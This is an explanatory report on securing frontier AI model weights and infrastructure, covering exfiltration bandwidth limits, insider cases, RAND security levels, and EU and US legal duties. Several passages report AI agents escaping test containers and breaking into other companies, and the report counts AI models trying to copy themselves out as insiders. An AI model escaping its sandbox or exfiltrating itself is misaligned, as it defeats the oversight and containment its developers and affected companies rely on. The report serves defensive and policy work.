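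The draft is weaker on keeping a data centre running. It names availability as one of its goals, but its three additions on physical protection cover escorts, doors and emissions. The NIST catalogue it builds on has controls for emergency power and temperature, so a laboratory that follows both has some protection. Those controls apply to any sensitive computer system, though, and weren't written with a state trying to stop a rival's training run in mind. Such a state could attack a substation or cooling plant outside the fence, which shielded rooms don't protect. In a short power cut the laboratory loses only the work since its last checkpoint, but replacing a large transformer can take many months. A laboratory with a second site can keep working, but it needs a copy of the weights there, which gives thieves another target.

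Attackers may also target people and offices rather than data centres. A Justice Department complaint alleges that on 10 April 2026 a man threw a destructive device at two San Francisco homes owned by the chief executive of an AI company, then tried to set fire to the company's headquarters. RAND includes personal protection for executives only at SL5, the security level meant to stop the most capable states. The alleged attack required far fewer resources than a state has, so companies shouldn't wait until SL5 to protect their staff.

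### Limiting how fast data can leave

Model weights are unusually large for secrets, which a developer can use as a defence. If hardware limits how fast data can leave the place where the weights are stored, even a thief with full control of the computers inside cannot copy the weights out quickly.

Take a model with one trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights), each stored in one byte. The file is one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. Dividing by the speed of the outgoing connection gives the time needed to copy it:

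| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy the model |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days |
| 100 kilobits per second | 2.5 years |

If the theft took 13 minutes, the thief could finish before anyone had read the first alert. If it took nine days, a competent security team would have a good chance of noticing, and after two and a half years the model would probably be out of date. The limit works even if nobody detects the theft, so Thiergart and colleagues treat it as the last barrier when everything else fails. They want hardware to enforce it so that an intruder can't raise it by changing a setting.

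The example leaves out several things that help the thief. Storing each number in half a byte would halve the file and cut the time from two and a half years to about 15 months, usually with some loss of quality. Other compression might shrink the file further. An intruder with several outgoing routes can use them all at once, so the limit has to apply to their total. Someone who carries out a storage drive avoids the limit altogether, and a drive that holds a terabyte fits in a pocket. The attacker can also use distillation, which needs the model's answers rather than its weights. However, legitimate traffic uses up part of the allowance, so a thief who wants to stay hidden has to send the weights out more slowly.

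The limit also affects honest users. If a token takes up about four bytes, 100 kilobits per second carries roughly 3,000 tokens a second. That might be enough for a small research group that wants only final results, but it is far too little for a public service. If one in ten of the 40 trillion tokens that Fireworks processes each day is part of an answer, the answers alone need about 1.5 gigabits per second, enough to copy out the terabyte model in an hour and a half. A provider could divide its service among many small enclaves with separate limits, but each enclave would need its own copy of the weights.

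Thiergart and colleagues suggest sending out less data, for example by releasing a model's answer without its intermediate reasoning. They acknowledge that this works only if the weights are much larger than the results people need.

Training across several sites is even harder, because the draft keeps each enclave in one building and forbids direct network links between enclaves. Any transfer above the limit has to travel on encrypted drives. Current methods for training one model at several sites exchange far more data than the limit allows, so the rule might make such training impossible. It also means that couriers would regularly carry the files that the limit protects. A stolen encrypted drive is useless without the key, so the laboratory has to keep the keys away from the couriers.

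The experts RAND consulted disagreed heatedly about these limits. Some thought them extremely useful and barely disruptive, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. Both groups could be right about different systems, because a low limit suits a model that only a laboratory's own researchers use but would make a model with millions of customers almost unusable.

Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had introduced preliminary limits on outgoing bandwidth around its model weights. As of July 2025, OpenAI instead blocked any outgoing connection it hadn't approved, according to Babel's Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times report. The July 2026 attack gave OpenAI reason to want both controls, because its agents got out through a service it had approved, and a bandwidth limit restricts how much data can go even to approved destinations.

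### Insiders and research secrets

An employee may not need to defeat any of these barriers. In October 2026 US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. The details come from prosecutors, and he is presumed innocent. *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI staff found the recorder on 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. OpenAI estimated that it had been planted about two days earlier. On 5 October security staff allegedly found a second, similar recorder in a bag with the engineer's wallet and identity card. The conference room hosted confidential discussions of research, product plans and business opportunities, according to *Saudi national accused of planting recording device in OpenAI executive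 conference room* (Compton and Casiano, 2026).

Prosecutors have since alleged that he also uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential files, according to Moon (2026) in *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*. A Reuters report in The Indian Express cites a court filing according to which he often communicated with a member of the Saudi royal family, who wanted him to join an AI start-up in Saudi Arabia. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reports that he was allegedly preparing to leave the United States. His lawyer says he "came to the US with a dream", Combs (2026) reports in *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’*. Even if the contact took place, a job offer from a member of the royal family would not prove that the Saudi government ordered the recording.

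The filing also alleges that the engineer used an AI tool meant for OpenAI's staff to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. Such a tool makes searching faster for spies as well as for honest employees. A company can limit the damage by letting the tool search only documents the user already has reason to read, and by monitoring queries for unusual patterns.

In another insider case, the Justice Department accused a Google engineer in 2024 of stealing more than 500 confidential files on AI while secretly working for companies in China. A jury convicted him in January 2026.

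*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, deals with techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better. An algorithmic insight may fit in a few lines of code or a short conversation. A microphone can therefore pick up an explanation of how to train a better model, even though it can't copy a trillion parameters. Limiting outgoing data also does almost nothing to protect something so small. At 100 kilobits per second, a 100-kilobyte file of source code leaves in eight seconds.

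Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal such insights and propose five levels of protection, parallel to the levels for weights. Their main recommendation is compartmentalisation, which means giving each person only the knowledge their work requires, so that few people have all of it. The first two levels mostly extend normal company practice. The third adds formal secrecy classifications and separate networks. The top two could require isolated buildings and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't say which insights deserve this treatment, because that depends on each insight's value and who might want it.

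OpenAI has tried a version of compartmentalisation since summer 2024. Babel describes a policy called "tenting", under which staff on the o1 model, then codenamed Strawberry, had to check that a colleague belonged to the project before discussing it in shared offices. But five people familiar with the company's practices told Reuters that OpenAI kept most of its code in one large repository, where anyone with access could read about projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity used to give it some protection, but AI agents can now search it quickly. OpenAI told Reuters that it keeps its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the large one contains no model weights.

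Both accounts may be accurate, because a company can guard its best-known project closely while leaving years of older code and documents open to most of its engineers. Open discussion also helps people have good ideas and attracts researchers from universities, so compartmentalizing information hinders research and recruiting in ways that security budgets don't include.

### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

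On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. Reuters said in a story carried by Daily Sabah that it couldn't verify the report. As newmoney points out, the rating describes how well the companies could resist an attack and doesn't mean that anyone had stolen a model.

Gupta quotes one critic on the record in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, said that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Gupta takes the rating to mean that the companies can deter cybercriminals and other non-state attackers, which is too generous for a company just below SL3. SL3 is also the first level that covers insiders, so such a company may not be ready for a disloyal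 employee either.

The companies' replies, as reported, don't really contradict the rating, since neither claims a higher level. Anthropic said it had invested heavily in protecting its weights and that the problem needed continued cooperation between companies and governments. Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic* reports that OpenAI called the security of its models a priority and said it used several layers of protection, including AI itself.

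According to Gupta, Anthropic had already acknowledged in its August 2026 risk report that its protections weren't sufficient against sophisticated insiders or against state hackers using advanced methods. It added that it didn't believe any leading developer had reached the necessary level. Anthropic's admission about its own protections is better evidence than the unnamed sources, because a company has little reason to understate its own security. Its remark about other developers deserves less weight, since it can't inspect their defences.

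Known break-ins are consistent with a rating around SL3 or below. In 2023 a hacker broke into OpenAI and took details about GPT-4, though OpenAI says the intruder reached only Slack channels open to the whole company. In July 2026 three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees, and from there reached internal systems, including the large code repository. In late October another start-up, Cathedral Systems, said it had entered Anthropic's systems and found Slack channels in which staff discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the data included some business contacts and basic user account records. The Indian Express, which reported all three incidents, does not say that any intruder reached model weights.

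Small companies carried out the two intrusions in 2026. A state has more people and more time, and it wouldn't announce what it had found.

### Speed, cost and the role of government

People disagree about how much research a company should give up to keep states from stealing its frontier model weights, and about whether that sacrifice would work.

Will DePue, who left OpenAI in April 2026, thinks that when AI companies compete, it is "more important" to their leaders "to move fast than to be secure". Some current and former OpenAI employees came to the same conclusion after raising concerns with management, according to Reuters. OpenAI replies that it invests heavily in security and has acted decisively on the risks it finds. One of Reuters' sources says the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August. If that is correct, OpenAI has accepted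 moving considerably more slowly, at least for a while.

Among the SL4 and SL5 measures, the experts RAND consulted disagreed most about those that would do the most harm to productivity, collaboration and culture. They also disagreed about how many people should be able to access the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or impossible. Better software could narrow this disagreement. If researchers can run their experiments through a program that never gives them the weights, a laboratory can cut direct access without cutting the number of people who do research on the model.

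The experts disagreed even more about whether SL5 would work. Some believed the SL3 measures were enough against every attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The first view is hard to accept after 2026, given what small firms did at companies said to be near SL3. The second is harder to dismiss, because RAND claims only that an SL5 system could "plausibly" stop most such operations.

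An imperfect defence can still be useful. By RAND's definitions, the leading institutions can carry out standard operations more than a hundred times a year, while even the most capable states can give only a handful of operations top priority. A laboratory that forces a state to use one of its top-priority operations makes theft much rarer. It may also gain time, which is valuable when a model becomes outdated in a year or two.

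The draft relies partly on encryption, which may be getting weaker. It requires two encryption devices from different suppliers on each link between distant buildings. Thiergart and colleagues already doubt whether this is enough against a state. In December 2026 the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, though it and other US officials said the risk was neither immediate nor widespread. A spy could record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later. This is less of a problem for weights, which lose value as newer models appear, than for diplomatic messages. Still, it is a reason to keep the best models in one building and avoid sending whole copies between buildings.

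Timing is the strongest argument for starting on SL5 now. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* predicts that without extra effort, SL5 will probably arrive only after AI systems have begun to automate AI research. The institute runs the task force and has an interest in making the work seem urgent, but the dates support its case. OpenAI expects to have an automated researcher by 2028, and the task force hopes to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, so the model could arrive before the building meant to protect it even if both plans succeed.

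A company can prepare for SL5 without accepting its restrictions yet. Designing one shielded building, asking chip makers for better isolation and starting to vet staff would slow down few researchers today, though these steps cost money and the company may never use the results. RAND generally advises completing one level before paying for the next, but makes an exception for slow measures when a company has to climb several levels within a few years. It seems right to start the slow SL5 measures now while putting most of the immediate effort into reaching SL3 properly, because the known intrusions didn't require a state's abilities.

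No private company can meet some parts of SL5 on its own. A company can't search government intelligence files when it vets a job applicant, and Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private vetting can ever be adequate. They suggest classified contracts, information sharing or new legal powers as possible solutions. Governments also have stronger encryption devices, and private firms can use the US programme of trusted chip factories only through government contracts. Rosen adds classified threat assessments and specialised expertise to these government resources.

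Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, places more of the responsibility on the companies. She told the Financial Times that they could do much more and "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Her position is compatible with Rosen's, since companies can limit access, divide up their code and search their meeting rooms without government help. EU law already places some duties on them, but a US requirement would apply more directly to the companies at the centre of the report.

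US laboratories employ many researchers from abroad, and Babel notes concern about growing xenophobia in American technology companies as competition with China intensifies. If government vetting excluded people by nationality, the laboratories would lose some of their best staff, and the vetting still wouldn't catch a citizen who sells secrets for money. Checking how people behave and limiting what each person can access would address both problems, and a laboratory can start doing so before any government decides what help to offer.

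## What European law requires, and of whom

The European Union already requires AI companies to do some of what American officials are still only urging. Its requirements for AI infrastructure are spread across several laws rather than one. The AI Act covers developers of the most capable models, the NIS2 directive covers cloud and data-centre operators, and the Cyber Resilience Act covers companies that make software and hardware. A company that fits more than one of these categories has duties under each law that covers it.

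### Developers of the most capable models

Article 55 of the AI Act requires the developer of a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The developer must also report serious incidents "without undue delay", according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text, *Article 55*. Systemic risk means, roughly, that a model is capable enough to cause harm across the whole EU market. The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Act applies to every company that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based.

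The Act does not define "adequate". Recital 115, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, extends the protection to the model's entire lifecycle "if appropriate". It gives weights, algorithms, servers and datasets as examples of what to secure.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail. Independent experts drafted it for the European Commission, and signing it is voluntary. According to the Commission, a developer that follows the Code can use it to show compliance with the Act, while others have to show compliance some other way.

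The security commitments are in the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online edition of part of the Code. A developer that signs must write down which attackers its defences should withstand. The list must include insiders and a non-state group of about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation, with their own attack infrastructure but no existing access to the company. These attackers are close to the ones that RAND's SL3 is meant to stop.

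The developer must add any other attackers it expects, given what its models can do. The Code does not name states here, but a developer whose model could help someone build a weapon would find it hard to justify leaving states out. Insiders include AI models that try to copy themselves out of the company.

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, rates frontier companies in general at about SL3, close to the Financial Times rating of OpenAI and Anthropic. If these ratings are right, the companies are at or just above the Code's minimum.

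An appendix to the Code lists measures in five areas:

| Area | Examples of listed measures |
|---|---|
| General security | Multi-step login, no sharing of accounts, email filters, rules on portable drives, regular updates |
| Storage and use of weights | A register of every copy, alerts if someone copies weights to an unmanaged device, encryption, confidential computing "as appropriate", searches of data centres |
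| Programs and people with access to weights | Explicit approval, checked at least every six months; security reviews of the software; limits on output |
| Insiders | Background checks, training, isolated environments for models, checks for tampering with training data |
| Testing and response | Outside reviews, simulated attacks, rewards for people who report flaws, monitoring of all networks and devices |

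A developer can replace any of these measures with another that achieves the same objective, but must justify the change in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. It can also phase the measures in as a model becomes more capable.

Developers don't have to protect a model this way if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. The exemption makes sense because a thief would gain little. A model can also become exempt just because another company releases a more capable open-weight one.

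The first 26 signatories in August 2025 included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Anthropic signed too, but Meta refused. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* records that xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and that the main Chinese developers had not signed by early 2026. Article 55 still applies to all of them if they sell systemic-risk models in the EU.

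### Cloud and data-centre operators

NIS2 is a directive, so each EU country has to write its rules into national law. The deadline was October 2024, but in May 2025 the Commission sent formal warnings to 19 countries that had not finished.

Article 21 of the directive requires operators to have incident-handling procedures, backups, plans to keep services running, access controls, encryption where appropriate, staff training, and checks on whether these measures work. Operators must also consider their suppliers' weaknesses. Senior managers must approve and oversee the measures, and they can be personally liable if they don't.

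NIS2 covers physical protection and availability as well as hacking. A 2024 Commission regulation that applies directly to cloud and data-centre companies covers power supplies, cooling and entry to buildings, so it addresses some of the failures on which the SL5 draft is weak.

An operator must send an early warning to its national authority or computer security incident response team (CSIRT) within 24 hours of discovering a significant incident. A fuller notification is due within 72 hours of discovery, and a final report within a month of that notification. Under the 2024 regulation, an incident at a cloud provider is significant if a suspected attack compromised the confidentiality of data that the service stores or processes. A data-centre company must also report unauthorised physical access to its building.

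NIS2 mostly excludes small companies, generally those with fewer than 50 staff and annual turnover of no more than €10 million. It also mostly excludes companies that run a data centre only for themselves, because the directive's introduction leaves in-house facilities out of its definition of a data-centre service. An AI developer that trains its models in its own building might therefore have no duties under NIS2 as a data-centre operator. Article 55 of the AI Act partly makes up for this by covering a model's physical infrastructure, but only if the model has systemic risk.

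### Makers of software and hardware

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to "products with digital elements", which include accelerators, drivers and any inference server that a company sells. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must ship them with secure default settings, keep a list of their main software components, and provide free security updates for a support period, normally at least five years. Under these rules, a manufacturer would struggle to justify an open control interface with authentication switched off, which Ray had for years.

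Reporting duties started earlier, on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer must report any severe security incident and any vulnerability in its product that it knows attackers are exploiting (Ravia and Hammer, 2026, *EU Cyber Reporting Obligations Take Effect on September 11*). The report goes to a national CSIRT and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through a single online platform. The manufacturer has 24 hours to give an early warning and 72 hours to submit the main notification. According to the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu, the final report on a vulnerability is due 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available, and the final report on an incident is due a month after the main notification.

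The reporting duty also covers products that were on sale before the law took effect. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the duty continues after the manufacturer stops supporting a product. A manufacturer doesn't have to search its old products for signs of attack, but it has to report any it learns of.

The malicious LiteLLM release of 21 October 2026 came six weeks after the Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties began. The Act counts an incident as severe if it introduces malicious code into a product. The company behind LiteLLM sells a paid edition and also offers a free one, so it probably counts as a manufacturer for at least the paid edition. As a manufacturer, it would have had to send an early warning within a day if the incident affected that edition. The same attack in March would not have triggered any duty under the Act.

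Volunteers who contribute code to a project they don't sell have no duties. "Open-source software stewards", organisations that support free software which other companies use commercially, have more duties than volunteers but fewer than manufacturers. The PyTorch Foundation, which hosts Ray and vLLM, would probably count as a steward. A steward must have a written security policy and cooperate with authorities. It must also report exploited vulnerabilities to the extent that it takes part in development, but authorities cannot fine it. These duties start only in December 2027. ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* is consistent with this, describing a tool for manufacturers "and, once applicable, open-source software stewards".

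The lighter rules are fair to organisations that earn little or nothing from the software, and heavier ones might lead some to close their projects. But the lighter rules also exempt the free version of a program like Ray from the duty to ship secure defaults. Instead, companies that build the free version into their own products will have to check the components they use and report any flaw they find to the maintainers.

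### Penalties and the first requests

| Law | Main duties apply from | Highest fine (whichever is greater) |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for models already on sale by then | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| NIS2 | October 2024, or whenever the country passed its law | At least €10 million or 2% for most large cloud and data-centre companies |
| Cyber Resilience Act | 11 September 2026 for reporting; 11 December 2027 for the rest | €15 million or 2.5% for breaches of the main duties |

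The Commission gained the power to enforce Article 55 on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines, as Stan (2026) describes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. An implementing regulation published on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, sets out how the Commission can get access to a model, including its source code, and bring in independent experts. Amendments in July 2026 postponed the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems such as recruitment software, but Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms that the power to fine developers of general-purpose models took effect on schedule.

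The AI Office sent its first requests for information later that month, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The earlier date is almost certainly right, because Euractiv reported the requests on 26 August and Mätzler's firm represents developers in the EU.

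Among other things, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, wanted to know how developers protect their models' physical infrastructure and prevent people or AI from stealing the models, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission did not send its questions to every leading developer, because it was already in close contact with some. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can make a further request and then impose a fine.

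In the autumn, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about the tests in which their agents broke into other companies, including how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

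Citing unnamed people, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

A formal case would test whether the AI Act covers unreleased models. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal research prototype. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such incidents. A Chinese legal commentary, Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), calls the exclusion a structural loophole.

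The Commission has some counterarguments. Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that stem from a model's development as well as its sale and use. Companies that signed the Code also accepted that they should manage risks during development, before a model goes on the market. Bloomberg's sources suggest the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

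These arguments are stronger for a prototype that becomes a product than for one that is never released. That is a serious weakness for infrastructure security, because a developer's most valuable model is often one it hasn't released yet.

### One theft, three sets of deadlines

Suppose that on Monday 1 February 2027, at 09:00, a large cloud provider based in Belgium finds an intruder. The intruder exploited an unknown flaw in a commercial inference server, escaped from its container and copied a model's weights. The model has systemic risk and is already on sale in the EU, and its developer has signed the Code. At noon on Wednesday the cloud provider tells the developer and the company that makes the inference server.

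| Who reports | To whom | Early warning | Main report | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider, under NIS2 | The Belgian authorities | Tuesday 2 February, 09:00 | Thursday 4 February, 09:00 | A month after the main report |
| Server's maker, under the Cyber Resilience Act | A national CSIRT and ENISA | Thursday 4 February, 12:00 | Saturday 6 February, 12:00 | 14 days after a fix, so 24 February if the fix comes out on the 10th |
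| Developer, under the AI Act and the Code | The AI Office | None | Monday 8 February | 60 days after it resolves the incident |

The developer has five days because the Code sets that limit for serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of weights. If the incident had seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, the limit would be two days. The developer must also update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident.

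Both companies' deadlines started running only because the cloud provider chose to contact them on Wednesday. NIS2 requires an operator to tell its customers, "where appropriate", about incidents that are likely to disrupt the service. Copying a model doesn't disrupt the service, so the developer may have to rely on its contract for a warning. EU data-protection law is clearer, because a company that processes personal data for a customer must tell the customer about a breach without undue delay. The provider would therefore have a firmer duty to warn about a stolen list of email addresses than about a stolen model. The duty matters because warnings can be slow, as when Fireworks took nine days to warn Notion.

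NIS2 also doesn't explicitly require the cloud provider to tell the server's maker about the flaw. Once the maker knows, it has to inform affected users. But if the server were a free community project with no commercial supplier, nobody would have to report the flaw under the Cyber Resilience Act in February 2027. Other SGLang operators faced a similar gap after the NEAR AI breach.

If the developer had not signed the Code, its duty to report the theft would be less certain. It would still have to report a "serious incident" without undue delay, but the AI Act defines such an incident by its results, such as death, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property. The theft alone might not qualify, although the developer's loss could arguably count as harm to property. Article 55 would not apply if the model did not have systemic risk, and most companies' fine-tuned models do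 not.

None of the three laws requires anyone to trace or recover the stolen weights. That would be a job for the police, and copies may already be outside the EU.

### How the American rules differ

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires transparency. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train the largest models must publish a safety framework. The framework must describe how they protect unreleased weights against theft and tampering, but the law doesn't specify which attackers to withstand or which measures to take. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, including when a developer doesn't follow its own framework. METR (2025) drafted an example framework that draws on both SB 53 and the EU Code, so a company can probably satisfy much of both with one document.

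SB 53 treats the theft of weights as a reportable incident only if it results in death or injury. The developer then has 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell a suitable authority if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. In the invented incident, the developer would have nothing to report to California unless somebody was killed or injured.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's law but shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. It allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act puts duties on the developers of frontier models, not on the cloud companies or software makers they rely on.

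Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on 29 September 2026 that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. An auditor who examined how a company stores its model weights could be more useful than a published framework. But the accord is legally unenforceable, so a company that ignored a bad audit would face embarrassment but no legal penalty under the accord.

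### Whether rules take time away from security

Security staff have reason to worry that these laws will keep them busy with paperwork. In the invented case, the three companies file five reports to three sets of authorities in eight days, while the staff who write them may also be trying to find out what the intruder took. A company such as Google or Microsoft, which builds models, runs a cloud and sells software, could have to file all five itself. According to NIS2's introduction, countries should make sure that reporting doesn't divert staff from handling an incident, but a small team would still have no extra time to do both.

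Companies can also follow a rule without achieving its purpose. The Code calls for developers to run models in isolated environments to reduce the risk of escape. OpenAI had signed the Code and gave each test its own container, but in July 2026 its agents still got out through a shared package service. The failure was in how the measures worked together, which is harder to check than whether each one is in place.

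Reporting flaws can also create risks. In October 2023 more than 50 security specialists signed an open letter against the planned 24-hour reporting deadline in the Cyber Resilience Act. They argued that a government database of unfixed flaws would attract thieves, and that governments might use the flaws for spying. The final law partly addresses these concerns. A CSIRT can delay passing on a notification for justified security reasons, under conditions that the European Commission set in December 2025. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that the agency must protect the information companies submit, though this duty doesn't make the reporting platform a less attractive target.

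The people who led the drafting of the Code's security chapter wrote it assuming that only 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to raise the threshold or find a better test. Otherwise, companies far behind the frontier would have to follow rules designed for OpenAI and Google, and the AI Office would have to read their reports.

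Binding rules nevertheless fix problems that companies have little reason to fix on their own. A stolen model can harm people who have no contract with its developer, and a company that hides a breach can avoid embarrassment while its customers' keys are still in use. The first requests also showed that authorities don't learn enough from voluntary disclosure, since Virkkunen's staff were reading about some incidents in the newspapers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the Code could act as a minimum standard and influence practice outside Europe. So far, though, the Commission has used its powers over general-purpose developers only to ask questions, and has issued no fines.

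Much will depend on who enforces the law. The drafting chairs wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff, with better pay and faster hiring, to compete with laboratories for experts. An official who doesn't understand cluster security will probably request another document rather than ask whether test machines share a login. There is also political pressure. According to Bloomberg, Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies, while *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that civil-society groups are urging EU leaders to back full enforcement.

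The reporting duties seem worth the effort because an early warning can be short and the information may help other operators. Detailed lists of measures are harder to justify unless regulators accept good alternatives, as the Code allows. One extra rule could add more protection than a longer list. The EU could require any supplier that suspects an intruder has reached a customer's data, keys or model to tell that customer within 24 hours, even if the investigation has barely started. The notice would take less work than the report the supplier already owes the authorities, and the customer could start replacing its keys the same day.

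## How security work is divided between and within organisations

European law sets duties for whole categories of company, but it seldom specifies which of two firms has to patch a particular server. The firms have to settle that by contract, and cloud companies publish shared-responsibility models showing which tasks customers must do themselves. Each organisation then has to assign its own tasks to specific staff.

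### Four published models

Microsoft divides an AI system into the platform that runs the model, the application built on it, and the way people use it. Responsibility generally lies with "whoever performs the tasks", so customers have more responsibility when they take over more of the system.

AWS's *AI Security Scoping Matrix* sorts customers into five scopes by how they use or build AI. In the first, staff use a public chatbot, and in the second, they use business software with AI features. Customers in the third scope build an application that calls another company's model, those in the fourth fine-tune a model, and those in the fifth train one from scratch. AWS suggests priorities for each scope, such as checking licence terms in the lower scopes and working out likely attacks from the third scope upwards.

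Oracle's account, by one of its field security officers, separates security *of* the AI (hardware and weights), *in* the AI (the data and instructions passing through it) and *with* the AI (using it for defence). The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, has five layers and a rule that every component should have exactly one accountable party.

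The table combines their answers for three common arrangements:

| What needs protection | Using an AI application | Calling a hosted model | Running your own model on rented machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Customer decides what to put in; vendor protects what it stores | Customer decides what to send and who may see it; provider supplies encryption | Customer |
| Weights | Vendor | Provider, but the models disagree about fine-tuned weights | Customer |
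| Inference server | Vendor | Provider | Customer |
| Identities | Customer decides who gets access; vendor runs the login system | Customer decides who gets access; provider supplies the tools | Customer; cloud company for the systems that control the rented machines |
| Hardware | Vendor or its supplier | Provider or its supplier | Cloud company |

A company that keeps the machines in its own building has to protect the hardware too.

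The customer keeps some responsibility for data and identities in all three arrangements, even if it runs nothing itself. Oracle counts programs as identities too, because an AI agent with a login can move data out of a company as easily as an employee can.

Microsoft recommends that organisations start with finished products such as its own Copilot, and that only those with deep expertise build their own models. This is sensible advice for a firm without security engineers, though Microsoft also benefits from it because it sells finished products. CoSAI lists drawbacks of using such products, including little insight into how the model behaves and dependence on the vendor's safety systems.

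### Where the models disagree or leave gaps

The four accounts differ most on fine-tuned weights that a provider hosts. Microsoft places weights in the platform layer, which the provider runs. AWS tells the customer to consider a fine-tuned model as sensitive as the most sensitive data that went into it, and to restrict who can use it. CoSAI makes the model provider accountable for fine-tuning in one table and gives the customer the fine-tuning decisions in another. Oracle doesn't cover hosted models as a separate case. After a theft like the one at Fireworks, the provider and the customer could each cite one of these accounts in their favour. A contract could make the provider responsible for guarding the stored weights, and the customer responsible for what data goes into the model and who may query it.

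CoSAI also breaks its own rule about a single accountable party. Responsibility for documents that an application retrieves and passes to a hosted model is "shared". For the most independent AI agents, the agent's provider and the application developer share accountability. For rented machines, the summary matrix marks every layer as managed by the provider but gives the customer full accountability for all of the layers. The more detailed tables in the appendix are a better basis for a contract.

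According to CoSAI, AWS had not published a shared-responsibility model for AI by May 2026. AWS's scoping matrix lists what customers should consider but does not set out who secures the hardware. AWS's *Generative AI* guidance adds that the provider of a managed service takes more responsibility for the service and the model. The matrix's five scopes fit badly for a firm that downloads an open-weight model and runs it unchanged on its own servers. The third scope, calling a model through an interface, is the closest, but this firm also has to secure the inference server and the model file.

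CoSAI defines a role for whoever serves the model, with duties such as checking model files as they load and running them in isolation. But its component tables have no column for that role and no row for the inference server. None of the four responsibility models clearly includes the outside developers who maintain inference servers such as SGLang, although operators depend on these developers for fixes.

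A good division of security work can shorten arguments after an incident by giving each party something specific to repair. CoSAI's *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong* (2026) describes the usual argument, in which the model provider blames the configuration, the cloud provider blames the customer and the application team blames the model. The paper instead divides responsibility among them, using the example of a chatbot that an attacker has manipulated into revealing personal data. The model provider is responsible for the model's known weaknesses and for documenting them, the cloud provider for keeping customers separate, and the application developer for the checks that should have kept the chatbot away from the data. The organisation that deployed the chatbot is responsible for classifying the data and deciding what the chatbot could read.

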